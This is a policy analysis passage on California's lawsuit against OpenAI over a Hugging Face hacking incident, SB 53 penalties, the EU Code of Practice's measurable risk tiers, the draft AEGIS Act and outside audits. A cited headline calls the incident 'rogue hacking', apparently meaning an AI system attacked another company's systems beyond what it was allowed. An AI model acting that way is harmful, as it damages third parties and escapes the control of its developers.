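California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena on OpenAI in September 2026 and sued the company on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) said the state was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state laws. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about such incidents.

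The suit apparently doesn't rely on SB 53. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta calls OpenAI a public nuisance and its safety promises deceptive, and wants a judge to order changes and take any profits from the risky practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to its published technical reports and strengthened safeguards. No fine under SB 53 appears to have become public by December 2026.

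Bonta alleges that OpenAI lacked the safeguards "necessary to adequately protect the public" (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). "Adequately" is as vague here as in any safety framework, but a judge may decide what it required. The deception claim could also limit self-serving readings, because it depends on what ordinary people would have taken the promises to mean, so a company can't defend itself with a meaning that only its staff knew. It can still protect itself by promising less, as it can under SB 53.

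The size of the penalty also depends on what counts as one violation. Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation under California's Unfair Competition Law, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). At that rate, 400 violations would equal one maximum fine under SB 53. If a court counted a separate violation for each of a million users, the total would be $2.5 billion.

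A private coalition of online safety and consumer groups also sued five leading AI companies on 12 November to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Only the attorney general can sue over noncompliance with SB 53, so the groups would need another legal basis for their claims.

### Measurable tiers and compulsory audits

The European Union's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, goes further than California on the wording of thresholds. The text that METR quotes requires developers to divide each serious risk into "measurable" tiers, including at least one higher than the model has reached. This restores some of what Anthropic gave up in 2025, because a company has to describe the next level of danger before its models reach it.

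| | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | Draft AEGIS Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the threshold? | The developer | The developer | Congress |
| What must be exact? | Nothing in the threshold itself | Tiers must be "measurable" | The number of casualties or the amount of damage |
| Who can reject a strained reading? | A court, if the attorney general sues | EU authorities | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |
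| What can follow? | Up to $1 million per violation | Fines under the AI Act | Suspension of the model |

Requiring a threshold to be "measurable" mainly settles how to prove that it has been crossed. A company could still choose a benchmark score that has little to do with danger, as xAI's cut-off shows, or set the threshold far too high to matter. The EU has more power to object than California does, because the AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover, or $600 million for a company with $20 billion a year in revenue.

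None of this guarantees that anyone independent will review the evidence. California's legislature considered outside audits in an earlier bill, SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it, and SB 53 left out the audit section. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, predicted that such provisions could come back under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

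Illinois will require audits from 2028. The audits could do a lot to limit vague terms if auditors may question whether a company interpreted "significant" fairly, but much less if auditors may check only that it held the right meetings and published its reports on time. The audits may also never take place, because the AEGIS draft would override state rules on third-party audits, as Business Today reports, and rely instead on evaluators who register with the Commerce Department.
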